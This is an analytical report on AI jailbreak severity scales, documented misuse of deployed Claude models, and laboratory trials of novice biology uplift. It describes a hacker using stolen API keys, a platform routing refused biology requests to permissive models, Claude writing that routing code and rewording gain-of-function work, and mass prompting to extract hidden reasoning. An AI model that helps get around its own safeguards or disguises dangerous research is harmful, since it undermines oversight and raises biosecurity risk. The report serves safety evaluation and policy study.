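The total sets the minimum severity level. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer cannot fix it quickly; or it becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting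 channels around the clock.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of servers ran. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on those servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at different times.

In the first two versions of the example, the date is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak gives an attacker an entirely new capability, so it counts as severe. In the third version, a present-day model finds the same flaw in the same way. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and drops to level 0.

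Suppose the jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain in 2021 and 1 on each of the other axes, for a total of 7. Today the capability gain score would be 0 and the others would be unchanged, so adding them would still give 3, but the special rule stops the scoring before that happens. The 2021 jailbreak also meets one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level, because the flaw was new, critical and in very widely used software.

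A score on this scale therefore needs a date, because it can rise as well as fall. A secret technique, for example, gets the full score for discoverability once someone posts it. Amazon's technique went from a private report to newspaper headlines within days, so its discoverability score would have risen sharply. It would also have scored high for ease of weaponization. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the technique made possible, its capability gain was zero and it would still have been rated level 0.

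Anthropic's scale conveniently turns the company's side of the dispute into a rule, since its first criterion is whether a jailbreak unlocks something new. Amazon helped draft the scale, which makes this less suspicious. The rule is also sensible for deciding what to fix first, because a developer with ten reported jailbreaks should start with the ones that give attackers new abilities.

The moving baseline is less suitable for judging whether a model is safe enough to sell because, as with marginal risk, a careless competitor would make everyone else's jailbreaks look milder. A fixed baseline like the one Anthropic used in 2025 would avoid this, though it would help little in deciding which fault to repair this week.

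The floor prevents an assessor from lowering the level after adding up the scores, but the assessor still chooses the scores. A company that wanted a mild result could give a jailbreak a low score for capability gain, and a zero there would decide the result. Whether other tools can "do the same" is often a matter of judgement, as the argument over Amazon's technique shows. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies already dispute the severity of the jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide alone when to fix them. A common scale gives both sides the same vocabulary, but outsiders still have no say in the result.

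### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the work moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Its executive director told a congressional hearing in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's proposal grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, so the Forum seems to have kept the draft's main idea.

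The larger change is that the proposal comes from the Forum, which includes OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic. That makes it a more plausible common standard than Anthropic's draft, which the company wrote with its Glasswing partners after its own dispute with the government. But no member seems to have announced adopting the scale or published a jailbreak's score under it. The June list of members also leaves out all the Chinese developers and xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four models to break in FAR.AI's July test.

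Ferreira compares the Forum's system to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) had already compared Anthropic's draft to CVSS, and looked for lessons in two decades of experience with CVSS and its rivals. A familiar problem with CVSS is that teams treat a severity score as a measure of risk, even though a severe flaw may never attract an attacker. Security researchers later built a separate system, EPSS, to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way, because even a precise score wouldn't measure how many people are trying to use the jailbreak.

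Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the Forum's version so far, but its scores are likely to cause trouble because outsiders usually couldn't check them. Developers keep the details of working jailbreaks secret, for good reason, whereas outsiders can often examine a software flaw and argue for a different score from the company's. A government tester such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could check jailbreak scores without publishing the techniques, and Anthropic has promised to tell government partners about significant jailbreaks quickly.

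Neither Anthropic's draft nor its June announcement proposes a severity level at which a government should order a model offline. That decision went wrong in June, or at least nobody could explain it. An agreed score attached to Amazon's report would have given officials a better idea of what the report described, but they would still have had to decide for themselves how severe a jailbreak must be to justify cutting off every user.

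## Misuse of deployed models and a laboratory trial with novices

Severity scales describe what a jailbreak could let someone do, but there is much less evidence of what people have done with deployed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It documents serious harm from hacking but no known harm from biological misuse. The best evidence on what a novice could do in biology without safeguards is a laboratory trial in which models from mid-2025 gave no clear advantage.

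### A hacking campaign on stolen keys

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, along with the software companies that serve them. The hacker used a purpose-built program to search the internet for exposed API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model, and so never needed an account. Rotating among the stolen keys mixed the malicious traffic with the owners' ordinary requests.

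Claude helped develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12–26 gigabytes of data, including records of political donors and private messages. The hacker also built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

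Anthropic's account of this campaign mentions neither a refusal nor a jailbreak, and it doesn't explain how the company found the hacker. Either the safeguards never triggered or the hacker got past them without much trouble. Both are plausible, because the hacker used older models whose safeguards against hacking were much weaker than Fable 5's.

Anthropic disrupted the campaign only after it had run for a month on stolen keys, which was too late for the 14 organisations. Monitoring can limit the damage from a long project, but hackers can do a great deal of damage in a few hours. One criminal group in the same report went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

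The harm that Claude added is harder to measure. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI mainly replaced labour that used to require a skilled team. That seems right for a lone hacktivist with 42 targets, but it is less obvious for a Russian espionage group that Anthropic also describes, because such a group could have hired a skilled team. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and nobody can observe what it would have done without AI.

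### Virologists who found another model

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, to make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work could help vaccine developers, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

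The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, which led staff to investigate. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer knew that the classifiers annoyed these customers, and the solution was to send the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that routed biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya project, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains of function. By then, the research had apparently moved beyond a proposal.

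This is the best real example so far of the problem FAR.AI raised, that people can switch to a less protected model. The classifier worked as intended, and a jailbreak tester would have recorded a success for the defence, but the scientists still got help. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, and it reports no release of a virus.

In a second biological case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considers too weak to need the classifiers, so protection depended on the models' limited capability. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help. That fits its earlier rating of these models, but both are Anthropic's assessments of its own product.

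In the other three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifiers are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were scientists working on subjects with legitimate uses. A stricter classifier would also block people developing medicines. Anthropic concludes that it needs to verify who the user is for this kind of research. That seems sensible, though the bans it describes show how easily people can hide who they are.

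### Why there were no Fable or Mythos cases

Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation, the copying of a model from its answers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so the case presumably involved Fable 5.

This is only weak reassurance, because Fable 5's June release and suspension meant the public could use it for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would publish 20 notable cases over the whole period, and that misusers would choose Fable 5 a fifth of the time when it was available. If its safeguards made no difference, the expected number of Fable cases would be 20 × 65/270 × 0.2, or about one, and the chance of seeing none would be nearly 40%.

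Investigations also take time, so the company may not have found misuse from August by the time it published. Most of the users it caught had little reason to try Fable 5, because an older model already did what they wanted. The absence of cases is consistent with strong safeguards, but the tests that attacked the safeguards are much better evidence of their strength.

The distillation cases include a real attack that used red-teamers' methods. An AI lab that Anthropic doesn't name sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making it reveal its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Protecting a model's reasoning is a different problem from blocking help with weapons, but the method of attack would be the same, so a low success rate per attempt isn't enough when an attacker can reuse whatever works.

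### What a company can't see

A threat report counts only the misuse that the company caught, which makes the typical offender look more careless than they probably are. Suppose 100 careless people and 20 careful ones misuse a model, and the company catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It would find 90 careless offenders and two careful ones. Careful offenders would make up 2% of the published cases but 17% of all cases.

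Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see all misuse of its models. It says that users who show overt bad intent are often unsophisticated, and that it can't track a propaganda campaign once the material leaves its platform. It discovered one Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators. The virologists' platform also used a service that doesn't let Anthropic retain the content of requests. When that platform sent a refused question to a competitor, only the competitor could have known what its model answered.

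Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they aren't representative even of the misuse it caught. It also doesn't give the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a failure rate to compare with the attack success rates that testers measure. Its closest figure comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

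Anthropic also has an interest in how the report looks, since a list of disrupted plots makes a company look vigilant. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (WDBO, 2026) notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety. However, Anthropic included several cases that make it look bad, such as Claude writing the code that helped users avoid its own refusals. The word "blocked" in the headline overstates Anthropic's success against operations that had already stolen large amounts of data.

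Reports from other companies would help correct these biases, especially if they covered the same users. There may be none to compare in biology, since Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible biological-weapons misuse on its platform. It mentions that Google published a tracker of distillation attacks in 2026 and that OpenAI has warned about such attacks since early 2025. Both concern the copying of models, so they provide little information about harm to anyone other than the developers.

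### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Since nobody has documented a biological attack that used a frontier model, researchers have to estimate the danger with experiments. Most earlier experiments asked people to write plans or answer questions, and the few done in a laboratory were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten.

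*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

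Participants used harmless materials to try five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to choose. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Safety classifiers were off during the trial. Hong and colleagues don't describe removing the models' refusal training, but refusals were probably rare because the tasks were harmless. Participants therefore had nearly unsafeguarded models, which is roughly what a perfect jailbreak would have given them.

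Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so a ratio above 1 means the group with AI succeeded more often.

| Task | Difference with AI | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
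| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 points | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

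Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Participants with AI lost confidence in its usefulness over the eight weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

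### What "no significant difference" allows

The result was a surprise. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the survey forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

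That was a reasonable response. Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, and it had more than doubled novices' scores in Anthropic's written planning exercise. The trial result suggests that better plans didn't make novices much more successful in the laboratory. The risk rating for mid-2025 models without safeguards should therefore be lower than planning and question-answering tests alone would suggest.

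But the trial is poor evidence that the models gave no help at all. So few people finished that the main comparison was between four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That range includes both zero and the two-point increase used in the invented example of residual risk.

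These percentages also don't measure the chance of making a weapon. The trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to get without attracting attention, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one project. But an attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. A developer could use the result to argue that uplift was probably modest, but not to justify removing its classifiers.

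### Newer models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

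Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that many people had failed at the DNA task because the models gave them wrong advice. Another explanation for the gap is the novices' lack of tacit knowledge. If that were the only explanation, better models might not change much.

In their last attempts, only 29 people in the AI group used both the right DNA fragments and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group as requesting the right materials, which made it seem that most of the failures happened during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct.

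A better model could have raised the AI group's success rate considerably. Sixty people in the group requested materials. If the model had given all of them correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, the group's success rate would have been about 32% instead of 16%. The internet group's rate was 18%. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the wrong fragments may also have been worse at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials could find more uplift.

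A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites research in which current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The research assessed the quality of the instructions, and a novice might still fail to follow them. But it is further evidence that a result from summer 2025 is a weak basis for rating a model released in late 2026.

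No later laboratory trial of similar size seems to have reported results. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous influenza virus, half with the company's Beam model and half with Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and it had no internet-only group, so it could show at most whether Beam helped more than a model people could already use. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

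The delay is partly inherent in this kind of research. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still predictive. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a frontier developer, and METR says the bigger obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them. Righetti also argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. This is the right approach, because by the time a trial shows the need, the model it tested will probably have a more capable successor.

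### More skilled users

The trial's results can't be applied to trained biologists either. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have struggled because they couldn't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. A virologist could do both, and already has the practical skills that the novices lacked. But an expert may also need less help, so it is unknown whether a model would help an expert more or less than a novice. Righetti warns that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

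This gap matters because the people in the five worrying biological cases that Anthropic has found were mostly working scientists, some with access to dangerous viruses. The classifiers and the best available trial both concentrate on novices.
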